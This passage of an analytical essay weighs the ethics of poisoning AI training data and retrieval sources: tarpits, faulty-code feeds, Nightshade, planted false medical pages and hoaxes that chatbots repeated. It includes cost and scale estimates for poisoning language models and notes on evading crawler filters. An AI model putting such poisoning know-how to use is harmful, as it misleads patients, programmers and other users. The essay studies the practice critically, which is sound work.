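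Keeping the sabotage secret therefore raises the amount in dispute from cents to millions. If an owner announced that crawlers would receive his posts with errors mixed in, developers would have a reason to skip the whole site, which might protect the posts with almost no harm to anyone.

### One owner among thousands

The owner of the faulty-code feed could reply that he is acting with others. Suppose 5,000 owners join a campaign that has a 1 in 20 chance of making a developer leave 100,000 sites alone, each of which would otherwise lose $1,000. The expected protection is $5 million. If the campaign forces the developer to spend $20 million retraining its model, the cost is four times the expected protection, which is within the limit of ten times. The campaign therefore seems acceptable, even though the same act was far out of proportion for one owner.

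Whether he can claim any of that protection depends on how we count one person's share of what a group does. In one well-known example, a villain holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown him. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems the victim may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. In another, a bank robber's lookout falls asleep and contributes nothing. Bazargan argues that he is still liable for what the gang does, because he joined its plan. Both examples concern attackers, but the reasoning seems to apply to defenders too. If people who join a project are responsible for the harm it does, they should also get credit for the protection it achieves.

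They have to count the protection and the damage in the same way. For each of its 5,000 participants, the campaign offers $1,000 of protection and does $4,000 of damage, the same ratio as for the whole campaign. It would be cheating for a participant to say that together they will force developers to pay for data but that his own few files can't hurt anybody, or for the developer to blame him for the whole $20 million and credit him with only the cent that his own files might save.

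If we count only the difference each person makes, we have to ask how likely one more site is to make the campaign succeed. That depends on how close the campaign already is. The search of 443 million documents found only one tarpit page, which suggests that today's tools are far from succeeding. On either way of counting, then, an owner needs reason to think the campaign could work before he can use its combined effect to justify his own part in it.

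The campaign's figures also depend on two of the disputes about liability and consent. McMahan's view suggests a lower limit if the developer acted in good faith. If the limit were twice the expected protection instead of ten times, the developer could be made to bear at most $10 million, and the campaign would be disproportionate. Several philosophers also hold that we may not defend somebody who validly refuses our help, and one proposal is to leave the benefits to such people out of the calculation. Some owners want their pages in models, for example shops that hope a chatbot will recommend them. If 60,000 of the 100,000 owners refused, the expected protection would fall to $2 million, and the campaign would only just be within the original limit of ten times.

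### If blocking would do

An owner who can keep crawlers out has a harmless alternative to damaging anything. McMahan gives the example of a woman who can either retreat safely and call the police or stand her ground and kill the man who threatens her. Both options are certain to save her life, so killing him is unnecessary. McMahan thinks she should sometimes choose the harmless option even if it is slightly less effective. If a careless person is about to paralyse her, and she can either kill him, which is certain to protect her, or do something harmless that is 99.9 percent certain to, he thinks she should do the harmless thing, because the extra tenth of a percentage point doesn't justify killing someone. He assumes that the less harmful option has already been chosen, then asks whether the extra harm of the other option is proportionate to the extra protection.

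If blocking stops four fifths of the crawlers on the tarpit owner's site, the rest still cost him $480 a year. Adding a maze with an even chance of stopping the rest would save him another $240 on average and cost the crawlers' operators $5, so he may use both.

The faulty-code feed fails this test because a server that can recognise a crawler and forward it to the feed can also refuse it, which protects the genuine pages just as well. Hidden links can also catch disguised crawlers, but they leave the genuine pages open to copying. The best reply is Cloudflare's, that a blocked crawler may come back in a new disguise. This may justify sending the crawler a decoy page, but not faulty code, because dull, accurate text would deceive it equally well.

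People whose data is taken don't have to make large sacrifices to spare a wrongdoer. If a victim can escape an attacker only by breaking the attacker's leg or by jumping off a ledge and breaking his own arm, he may break the leg, even though a broken arm is the smaller injury. So the illustrator doesn't have to take down the portfolio that brings in her clients, or hide it behind a login. But adding a line to robots.txt takes her almost no effort and should keep Common Crawl away.

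The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that a defender's earlier failure to keep milder options open counts against her only when the attacker isn't to blame. An owner who never asked crawlers to stay away would therefore find it harder to justify damaging, as a last resort, the system of a developer that acted in good faith.

Philosophers disagree about whether an owner wrongs a developer by poisoning its model when a block would have been enough. McMahan thinks he does, and that even a culpable wrongdoer is then entitled to partial compensation. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, would distinguish culpable developers from innocent ones, since he thinks only culpable aggressors lose certain rights against unnecessary defence. Frowe allows that defensive force might not be the least harmful option, but she says it "must be a means of averting a threat". Faulty code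 that gets into a model but keeps none of the owner's pages out doesn't meet even that requirement.

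## Who else is harmed?

A defender has to weigh what she protects against the harm she does, both to the attacker and to people who attacked nobody. Programmers may copy faulty answers from a chatbot trained on sabotaged data, and patients may believe false ones. Traps meant for AI companies can also affect archives, search engines, blind readers and small groups that build open models.

False information on a web page can reach a chatbot's users through training or through live search. If a developer trains on the page, the falsehood takes months to appear and stays until somebody retrains the model. If a chatbot fetches the page to answer a question, the falsehood can appear within hours, and the company can remove it almost as fast. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions planted in fetched documents are often a more pressing danger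 to deployed medical software than poisoned training data. A false fact in a fetched document can also reach users, even if the document contains no planted instructions.

### Medical falsehoods in training data

The best evidence on training comes from a study by Alber and colleagues at New York University, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they started with The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 percent of The Pile's documents mentioned these topics. The researchers used a language model to write convincing false articles, made copies of The Pile in which these articles replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the material on one of the three fields, and trained new models on the copies.

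The new models gave more false answers on the chosen topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles had not targeted. Similarly, poisoned pictures of dogs spoil an image generator's pictures of huskies. When the researchers reduced the false material to 0.001 percent of the training data, more than 7 percent of the model's answers still contained false information.

Clean models also make medical mistakes, so the 7 percent doesn't measure the effect of the poison. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers at that level, on questions designed to provoke them. This could be a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model gave seven harmful answers per 100 questions, a relative rise of 4.8 percent would add about one harmful answer per 300 questions, and a rise of 4.8 points would add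 about one per 20. Either would matter in a model that millions of people ask about their health.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have released them. Further training and more careful prompts didn't repair them. The team therefore proposed a program that checks the model's answers. It finds the medical terms in an answer and looks up how they are related in a *knowledge graph*, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, reports that the program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content and can run on consumer hardware. About 19 of every 100 passages it flagged were harmless, and it could also reject a true statement about a new drug because the database is out of date.

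The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion words and parts of words, would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100. But they put their false articles straight into the training data, while the publisher of false medical pages needs crawlers to find his pages and filters to keep them. FineWeb's procedure kept about a third of ordinary English pages, so at that rate he would have to publish about 120,000. Writing them would still cost about $300, but a few dozen pages from one angry person would probably have no effect on a trained model.

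### False pages in live search

Misleading a chatbot through live search takes far fewer pages. BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. According to his account, quoted by Schneier, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers above Google's search results and ChatGPT all repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat the claim more seriously.

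Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, but it failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that by then his claim was on several sites, including the BBC's, which had repeated it to expose it. He expects chatbots to be reliable about Plato, because countless pages agree, and unreliable about subjects that few pages cover. In medicine, this would make patients who have rare diseases or take new drugs the easiest to mislead. Germain also found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product.

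In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 members who post absurdities for AI models to absorb. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) quotes one post claiming that Vice President Vance, also dead, had bitten Trump on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s recommendation. A site called WKNA49 then ran the story as news. *Incident 1644* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that Search Assist cited WKNA49 alongside an unrelated ABC News report, and that DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, saying someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist writes its answers from pages it finds on the web, so the falsehood almost certainly came through live search.

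Nobody on Reddit was likely to believe the post, which appeared alongside claims such as vanilla soy lattes being legally three bean soup. But Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes the version on WKNA49, which left out the crayon and attributed the advice to "sources familiar with the situation", so most signs that it was a joke were gone before the search tool cited it.

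The false report probably did little harm, because anyone could check within seconds that the president was alive. The same trick does more harm when it damages something that many people maintain together. In August 2026 Google falsely reported the death of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after somebody maliciously edited his Wikipedia page. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026) records that both Google and Wikipedia had to step in. Neither Wikipedia's volunteers nor Altman's relatives had any part in the quarrel.

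### Why a false fact travels further than a cloak

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye complaint called bixonimania to show her students how language models pick up information. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. They stated in one paper that it was entirely made up, and in the acknowledgements they thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Some chatbots brought it up when users asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

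In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that a chatbot would first go through conjunctivitis, allergies and other real causes. A peer-reviewed journal later published a paper that cited the invented condition as real, and she thinks this made the chatbots more likely to treat it as genuine. She doesn't distinguish answers based on training data from those based on live search, but the early ones came so soon after the posts that most probably came from live search.

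A false statement can spread beyond its original file because people and chatbots restate it in their own words and leave out the warning. The server that hosted the two preprints has taken them down, but that doesn't correct what others wrote after reading them. A cloak can't spread this way. If a stranger reposts the illustrator's cloaked drawing, people still see the drawing, and a developer who copies it has one more spoiled file.

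Nightshade's effects would spread further than a cloak's, but a user who asks for a picture of a cow and gets a car knows at once that something is wrong. Faulty code is harder to notice, so a programmer may build it into a product and publish the code, which other programmers and later crawlers may then copy.

### Small developers, archives and readers

Large companies can run collected code to test it, pay for licensed text or have another model rewrite what they collect. University groups and volunteers who build open models often depend on Common Crawl and public filters, and those filters let much of Poison Fountain's output through. The developers the poisoners resent most are therefore best able to remove the poison. So far, the harm to small developers is a possibility that has not been measured.

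A small developer isn't always a bystander, since a lab that trains on Common Crawl uses people's pages without asking, just as a corporation does. But poison can affect a group that respects every opt-out it can find as well as one that ignores them all. The owners of the tarpit and the faulty-code feed can use robots.txt to keep Common Crawl away, but the publisher of false medical pages wants every crawler to read them.

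Common Crawl also serves people who study language or the web, and they have to filter out every generated page it stores. A search engine caught in an unmarked maze wastes requests, and its users lose a site they might have wanted. Refusing access can also harm others. In 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving most Reddit pages because AI companies had been copying Reddit's content from the archive, and future historians will lose those pages.

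Blind readers suffer the most direct harm. ShieldFont makes their screen readers speak the decoy words, so they lose the whole article, which sighted visitors can still read normally. Hidden links can cause trouble too, because screen readers still announce some links that sighted visitors can't see. Cloaks might mislead software that describes pictures to blind people. The illustrator can prevent most of that harm by writing a description beside each picture, which blind visitors need anyway.

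Tarpits also waste electricity. If each maze made its owner's server draw an extra 50 watts all year, ten thousand mazes would use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much as 400 American homes. If poisoned data forced a developer to repeat a training run that kept 10,000 chips busy for two months, at a kilowatt each, the repeat would use more than three times as much as the mazes. A crawler's operator shares responsibility for the electricity a maze uses, because the operator can withdraw the crawler at any time. A maze that drives crawlers away may also save power overall.

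### What a source may do to bystanders

A woman may break the arm of a man who is trying to break hers. If her only means of escape would also break a passer-by's arm, most people think she may not use it, because the passer-by has lost no rights. McMahan calls the limit on harming people who, like the attacker, are liable to be harmed *narrow proportionality*, and the much stricter limit on harming everyone else *wide proportionality*.

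Many philosophers also think it matters whether the harm is part of the plan. This idea, the *doctrine of double effect*, goes back to Thomas Aquinas. The usual example compares two pilots in a just war. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill civilians next door. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Both foresee the deaths, but only the terror bomber needs them for his plan to work. On this view, bombing the factory may be permissible if destroying it is important enough, but the terror bombing is wrong even if it would achieve as much.

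Thomson objects that whether a raid is permissible can't depend on what the pilot intends. If she is right, we should compare only the harms, benefits and alternatives. We can still ask whether any given tool would achieve its purpose if no bystander suffered.

A tarpit would still serve its owner's purpose if no human reader ever wandered into it. Whether the same is true of the faulty-code feed depends on its owner's strategy. If he hopes that the developer will find the bad code before release and tire of cleaning it up, he doesn't need any programmer to receive a wrong answer. But TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a campaign to make AI systems too unreliable to trust. People lose trust in a chatbot when it misleads them, so such a campaign uses the people it misleads as a means to its end.

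We can put invented figures on the stricter limit too. L is again the loss the source faces, p the chance of averting it, and B the harm to bystanders. Turning the trolley kills one person to save five, so suppose that

B ≤ (1/5) × p × L

The tarpit owner expected his maze to save him $1,200 a year, so the acceptable harm to bystanders is up to a fifth of that, or $240 a year. If 20 readers a year land in the maze by mistake and lose a minute each, the harm is about $10 a year, valuing their time at $30 an hour.

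The campaign of 5,000 owners is expected to prevent $5 million in harm, so it may impose at most $1 million in harm on bystanders. If two million programmers each lose ten minutes to faulty answers, the harm comes to $10 million, whether or not the developer gives in. That would be too much even if the campaign were allowed to do bystanders as much harm as it is expected to prevent. To justify the campaign, the owners would need poison that causes trouble for the developer but almost never affects users.

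Only some users of an image generator are bystanders. A man who types the illustrator's name to get free pictures in her style is doing what she objects to, so she may spoil his results. Someone who asks the same generator for a birthday card has done nothing to her, even though the company earns money from both users.

### The false medical pages

Someone who publishes false medical pages to sabotage a model can't excuse the harm to patients on either view of intention. Even if he has nothing against patients, deceiving them is part of his method if the model loses its reputation because they believe its bad advice. He may hope that a tester will catch the errors first, but he can't ensure this, because a chatbot can fetch the pages the same day and patients can find them through an ordinary search.

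Suppose his essays are worth $1,000 and his pages are certain to protect them. He could then impose at most $200 of expected harm on bystanders. If we value a life at $10 million, which is near the figure American agencies use, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a patient amounts to $1,000 of expected harm, five times that limit. In fact the pages protect nothing, because crawlers can still copy the essays. A patient might also sue him, but publishing the pages would be wrong even if no court could trace the injury to him.

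Osmanovic Thunström also published false medical information, and she could not fully control where it went. She did so to expose a weakness that could hurt patients, and she tried to limit the harm by choosing a mild complaint, consulting doctors and patients, and labelling the papers as inventions. Her purpose and precautions make the experiment defensible, though the journal paper shows that careful precautions can fail. Germain took similar care over a much smaller risk. He used real colleagues' names only with their permission, and avoided calling himself the best technology reporter because people might have believed it.

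### Whether the developer or the user took the risk

Some defenders of poisoning blame the developer for any harm to users, because the developer chose to use unchecked data. This argument has some merit. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that AI companies are "prepared to take the poisoning" to get the other benefits of Reddit's text. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) blames the rabies story on both a coordinated attack and a search tool that combined its sources badly, and thinks DuckDuckGo had no good reason to add AI at all.

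Developers who fail to check their training data share the blame for harm to their users, but that doesn't excuse the person who planted the bad data. If a restaurant's cooks steal mushrooms from a neighbour's garden and serve them without looking, and the neighbour has planted death caps there knowing where they will go, both the cooks and the neighbour have wronged the guests. Blaming the developer is most reasonable when any competent developer would have caught the material. A company that sells a model trained on a tarpit's nonsense text has mostly itself to blame. The argument is weak for text written to look sound, and it doesn't apply at all to a patient who reads a false page directly, because no developer is involved. How much checking developers owe their users is a separate question.

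Another answer is that users can be warned. Search Assist's help pages say that a program generates the answers, and the answers link to their sources. Germain doubts that this protects many people, since Google's AI answers have cut the visitors it sends to other sites by as much as 70 percent for certain searches. A general warning is also not enough because people who know that chatbots make mistakes have accepted the risk of accidental errors, but not of errors that someone causes on purpose.

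A warning about particular pages would help more, but chatbots can leave it out, as they did with the bixonimania papers. A poisoner who wants the model to absorb his text also has no reason to write one. Some people at risk never see any warning. A patient may not know that her doctor asked a chatbot, and people who use a payroll program can't tell which lines its programmer copied from a chatbot.

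## Does it matter whether the aim is protection or protest?

Some people who spoil data for AI want to keep their own work out of models, while others want to make developers ask permission and pay. A few want to damage AI itself, whoever owns the data. An illustrator who cloaks her portfolio is protecting her own work, but someone who hopes to change an industry is protesting. Philosophers judge protest partly by how openly people do it and whom they are trying to persuade.

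### What the makers say they want

Nightshade's makers mostly want AI developers to pay for the pictures they train on. University of Chicago Magazine describes the tool as a copyright protection mechanism, and the team's paper, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nightshade Data Poisoning Tool Could Help Artists Fight AI*, calls it a "last defense" against scrapers that ignore opt-outs. But Nightshade protects an artist's pictures only indirectly, by making unlicensed pictures risky to train on. A company could satisfy Nightshade's makers by buying licences for the pictures it uses and leaving the rest alone.

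Aaron B suggests two uses for his tarpit, Nepenthes. Site owners can run it "defensively", filling a site with false addresses so that a crawler is unlikely to reach the real pages, or "offensively", to waste AI companies' computing power. His own reasons are political. He told 404 Media that the world was slipping into fascism, that "we can't boycott or vote our way out", and that people had to start "causing real pain to those above". In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, he urges people to fight back "even if it's not successful". But the owner of an overloaded site can run Nepenthes without sharing these views, so its maker's politics don't settle whether a particular use is defensive.

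Poison Fountain's members say they want to damage AI systems, and their reason is that they regard the technology as a threat to humanity, not that it uses anyone's data. According to Futurism, the project's website cites in support Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who shares that view. If developers licensed every page they trained on, the Nightshade team would have what it wanted, but Poison Fountain would still be trying to break the models.

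Its members could say that they are defending humanity. Most philosophers think anyone may defend other people against a lethal attack, and a real threat to human survival would justify far more than feeding bad code to AI models. But the members would still have to meet the usual conditions, including a reasonable chance of success, and one of them has cast doubt on that chance. The unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that there is no way to stop the technology now that it has spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons". If so, poison can at best slow it down. Poison might also make AI more dangerous to the people who depend on it. TechRadar points out that the models in hospitals and banks often rely on narrower data and have fewer security checks than ChatGPT.

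Even people who like AI seldom object in principle to artists protecting their work. In pro-AI communities on Reddit, Zhang and colleagues found 63 posts about cloaks, poison and tarpits, almost all about image tools. Of the fourteen critical posts, six doubted that the tools work and two said that artists are free to use them, but none opposed their use in principle. The sample is small, and it doesn't show how the same people would regard Poison Fountain.

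### Poisoning as civil disobedience

In April 2026 Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University argued, in an article republished by Stuff, that data poisoning may be a form of ethical civil disobedience. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and with sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. They argue that poisoning could serve justice, even if it is unlawful, when AI companies operate with the state's approval in ways that harm people's privacy, copyright or jobs. They concede that because users trust AI too much, poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

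The hotel comparison shows their difficulty. A guest who gets salt in his coffee knows it at the first sip, complains to the hotel and orders another cup, but a programmer who gets faulty code from a chatbot may not find out for months.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls called civil disobedience a stabilising device of a constitutional system, "although by definition an illegal one". He defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act that breaks the law, usually in order to change a law or policy. In his view, protesters who act openly and accept the legal consequences show the majority that they are sincere and respect the law in general. He thought such acts were justified against clear and substantial injustice, normally after good-faith attempts to use legal means had failed. He added that if too many groups with equally good claims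 disobeyed at once, respect for the law might break down, so they might have to hold back or take turns.

Civil disobedience involves breaking the law, so some of our cases don't need this defence. The illustrator almost certainly breaks no law by cloaking her own pictures, and the tarpit owner probably doesn't either. The owner of the faulty-code feed might be breaking the law, so he has more reason to ask whether Rawls would excuse him.

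Secret sabotage would fail Rawls's condition that civil disobedience be public. He compared civil disobedience to public speech, and a protest that nobody knows about can't persuade anyone. Poison Fountain's members are anonymous and its links are hidden, so a developer that trains on its poisoned code may never learn that anyone was protesting. Ars Technica reports that site owners who run Nepenthes are also discouraged from announcing it, so that crawlers that ignore robots.txt face unknown consequences.

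Some philosophers think Rawls asked for too much openness. Kimberley Brownlee, for example, allows protesters to keep their plans secret if they own up afterwards, since a warning may let the authorities stop them. A poisoner could do the same by waiting until a developer has released its model and then explaining what he did and why. But users would bear any harm from the poison between the release and his explanation, and the developer might not find every bad file even with his help.

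He could also announce the poison in advance. Suppose a thousand illustrators sign a statement that from 1 January their galleries will contain pictures poisoned with Nightshade, and that they will stop when developers ask permission. This would satisfy Rawls's requirement of publicity. The warning would probably lead developers to skip the galleries, but the illustrators would have withheld their work and told everyone why. Open poisoning can therefore help people who want developers to pay, but not people who want to break the models.

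*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper that presents data poisoning as a response to unequal control over data, stresses that resistance must be nonviolent. Faulty code is not violent in any ordinary sense. Rawls also ruled out acts likely to injure people, so the false medical pages could not count as civil disobedience on his account.

Accepting the penalty is hard for someone who hides his name. If Poison Fountain's members do work for AI companies, they have an obvious reason to stay anonymous, but their anonymity prevents their employers and the public from holding them to account. The activist Guido Reichstadter, by contrast, went on hunger strike against Anthropic under his own name to protest the race to build ever more capable AI, and he bore the hardship himself.

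Legal means sometimes work. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts how Google's employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause training for six months, but the developers did not pause. Artists, authors and newspapers are still in court, so it is too early to say that legal action has failed. An illustrator who can't pay her rent might fairly answer that she can't wait years for a final judgment, and Rawls allowed that in extreme cases people need not try legal means first.

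She would probably find it harder to meet the condition of clear injustice. Rawls thought that civil disobedience was best suited to opposing violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, because everyone can see them. People disagree much more about whether an economic arrangement is fair, and he preferred to leave such questions to ordinary politics. A demand for licence fees is mostly economic. Artists who object to any use of their work, paid or not, are closer to claiming a liberty, but the public has not accepted that claim the way it has accepted the right to vote.

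### The case for uncivil resistance

Candice Delmas thinks that conditions like Rawls's exclude too many people whom we admire. The people who hid runaway slaves in nineteenth-century America worked in secret and tried not to get caught. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018) she defends *uncivil disobedience*, principled lawbreaking that may be covert, anonymous, destructive or deliberately offensive. Philosophers often justify obeying the law by appealing to duties such as supporting just institutions and helping people in danger. Delmas argues that when the law is unjust or leaves people in danger, the same duties can require breaking it, and secrecy or force may be the only means that would work. Resisters must still take other people's interests seriously and avoid needless harm, in her view.

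Delmas gives the poisoner his best defense for acting in secret. If a wrong is serious enough, she argues, he need not identify himself or wait to be arrested. But in her cases, secrecy protected people in danger and deceived slave owners. The faulty-code feed also deceives the programmers who will rely on the model. On her view, he would have to show that the wrong was grave, that secrecy was needed to stop it, and that he had taken care to protect those programmers. The last would be very hard to show, because the feed invents new errors for every request.

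*Technologies of Resistance to AI* (Agnew, McKee and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, also argues that people should be able to resist AI. It proposes judging a tool of resistance by whose consent it needs, what skills it requires, how fast it works and how risky it is. A robots.txt file does badly on consent, since it works only if the crawler's operator cooperates. A cloak does better, at least while it resists removal, because it needs nobody's permission. These tests measure whether a tool gives power to its user, and a tool could pass all four and still mislead a patient who relies on the sabotaged system.

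Marcin Wilkowski, who writes a Polish blog on digital humanities, doubts that poisoning is resistance at all. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) starts with Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a cat who, according to Google's AI answers in February, wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski says such stunts easily show how limited these systems are but hardly count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. He seems right about the cat, since no artist gained anything from the stunt. A campaign with a stated demand, like the illustrators' announcement, would be a better candidate for resistance.

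### How many people does it take?

Protesters can put pressure on a company without deceiving anyone. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies the power the public has because companies' technologies depend on its data. People can withhold or delete their data (a *data strike*) or give it to a competitor (*conscious data contribution*). They can also poison it.

Researchers have simulated the two honest methods. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen deleted some users' data from recommender systems, which suggest films and other products, and retrained the systems. A moderately large strike reduced accuracy to that of the best systems in 1999. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* puts the loss of accuracy at 50 percent if 30 percent of users strike. Strikers bear some of that loss because they no longer get suggestions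 based on their own tastes.

Giving data to a competitor takes fewer people. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"*, imagined a large company with everyone's data and a small rival with almost none. They tested two recommendation tasks and two tasks that involved sorting images or text into categories. When 20 percent of users gave their data to the rival, it got at least 80 percent of the way to the best possible performance on every task. In some cases, 5 percent of users were enough to get it halfway.

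The reason is that a model learns a great deal from its first data and less and less from each further batch. This helps the rival and protects the large company. In the simulations, a rival that has received a share s of the data should do as well as a large company that has lost a share 1 − s, because both then hold the same amount. If a fifth of the data gives 80 percent of the best performance, then

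1 − s = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

so four fifths of the users would have to strike to bring the large company down to that level. This is much less encouraging than the study of recommender systems, partly because that study also counted what the strikers themselves lost.

These simulations are a poor guide to models trained on the web. They assume that a company's users can delete their data and that the company then trains again. The illustrator has no account with the developer of an image generator, and her old pictures are in collections she can't remove them from. She can withhold new pictures, and she could help a competitor by licensing her work to a developer that pays.

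People have sometimes influenced companies by leaving. In January 2021 millions of users moved from WhatsApp to rivals such as Signal and Telegram after Facebook, its owner, said it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company. Facebook postponed the change. But Ali Alkhatib, a researcher in San Francisco, told MIT Technology Review that it is very hard to keep people committed to a collective campaign. He also worried that poisoning might simply make more work for the people who clean and label companies' data.

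Much of the appeal of data poisoning is that a small group can achieve more with it than by withholding data in a strike. Vincent and colleagues suggest that a group could also poison some of its data and offer the "antidote" in return for a concession. But they call poisoning "inherently deceptive" and warn that it makes the service worse for other users. They expect vandalising shared resources such as Wikipedia to do more harm than good, because it would hurt readers everywhere and companies that nobody meant to target. If a company finds and deletes the poisoned data, the campaign becomes an ordinary data strike.

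The bargain also differs from a union's. Strikers threaten to stop doing work they were free to refuse. Someone who poisons data and then sells the antidote threatens to leave the damage in place unless the company pays, which looks more like blackmail unless he was entitled to do the damage. A strike also succeeds only if many people join it, so its success is some evidence that the public shares the complaint, whereas twenty people with an effective enough poison could succeed without convincing anyone else.

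### Poison from the police

Authorities sometimes support poisoning. The Australian Federal Police and Monash University are developing Silverer, a tool people could use on their photographs before posting them. According to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, criminals often make deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, by fine-tuning a model on a few of the victim's pictures. Silverer adds a subtle pattern to each picture, and the model learns to reproduce the pattern instead of the person. The police hope this will hinder scammers who fake celebrity endorsements and people who make sexual images of children. A police commander compares Silverer to speed bumps on an illegal racing strip. The tool is still a prototype.

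The police call Silverer data poisoning and urge the public to consider it. In this report's terms it is mostly a cloak, because it spoils the imitation of one person and doesn't affect models that never train on her pictures. It alters pixels much as Glaze does, but few people would say that a forger of child abuse images has a legitimate interest in a working model. Its reception therefore shows that spoiling somebody's training data is not wrong in itself. It doesn't show that an artist's complaint is as serious as a deepfake victim's, or that Nightshade is legitimate, since Nightshade changes what a model draws for people who took nothing.

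Defences against poisoning can't distinguish good causes from bad ones either. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, observe that a face-recognition system can't tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They imagine a government that uses such a system against a peaceful protest. When the protesters put on masks, the government improves its software to recognise masked faces. The protesters then try clothing and spectacles designed to confuse the cameras, and the government switches to scanning irises or recognising people by how they walk. Each of the government's changes counts as better security, but the protesters end up under closer surveillance than when they started.

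Their example is about people hiding from a model, but the warning also applies to poisoned training data. A program that learned to strip Nightshade from pictures could perhaps learn to strip Silverer too, so it would help both a developer cleaning its data and a criminal making deepfakes. Albert and colleagues also discuss attacks that reveal whether a picture was in a model's training set. Blocking these attacks protects the privacy of the people in the data, but it may also deprive the illustrator of the evidence she needs to go to court instead of poisoning anything.

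## What do developers owe to people who have not agreed?

People who poison data often say that developers have left them no better way to refuse. The strength of that excuse depends on what developers owe to people who never agreed to training, and on how much of it they already do. Developers can easily give a crawler an honest name, but nobody can yet reliably remove a person's work from a finished model. A developer might owe the first and not the second, so each possible duty needs its own argument.

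### Saying whose crawler it is

A site owner who doesn't know whose crawler has visited can't refuse it, complain about it or sue over it. Developers therefore owe it to people to name their crawlers honestly, even if training wrongs nobody. The large developers publish their crawlers' names. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also promise to explain how their crawlers treat robots.txt and to offer automatic notice of changes. But a crawler's name is a line of text sent with each request, and any program can copy it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which malicious crawlers posed as ones that sites restrict less.

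Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) are working on Web Bot Auth, which would let a crawler prove its identity cryptographically. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, criticized part of this work in a June 2026 article that the blog Techdirt republished. EFF accepts that overloaded sites need help, but it fears that sites will admit only crawlers on an approved list and charge for a place on it, which would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups.

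A reporter who collects evidence about a company from its own website has good reason to stay anonymous. A developer gathering text for a commercial model has no such reason, so it can owe people its name even if the reporter doesn't. But a server that blocks every unidentified visitor also blocks the reporter.

### Honouring a refusal

The duty to honour a refusal is easy to defend because obeying one takes a developer little effort. Developers may answer that refusals leave them with poorer data. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28 percent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in the C4 training set became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. But this shows only that the material was valuable, not that developers were entitled to it. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, from the newsletter digitalmedusa, raises the better objection that a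 broad refusal can also block the summaries and translations through which some people read the web. A refusal limited to training would avoid most of that harm.

Many site owners have refused to let crawlers take their data. The IPTC, a news-industry standards body, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3 percent of the sites it checked disallow Common Crawl's crawler and 38.5 percent disallow ByteDance's. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that some publishers now disallow bots by default.

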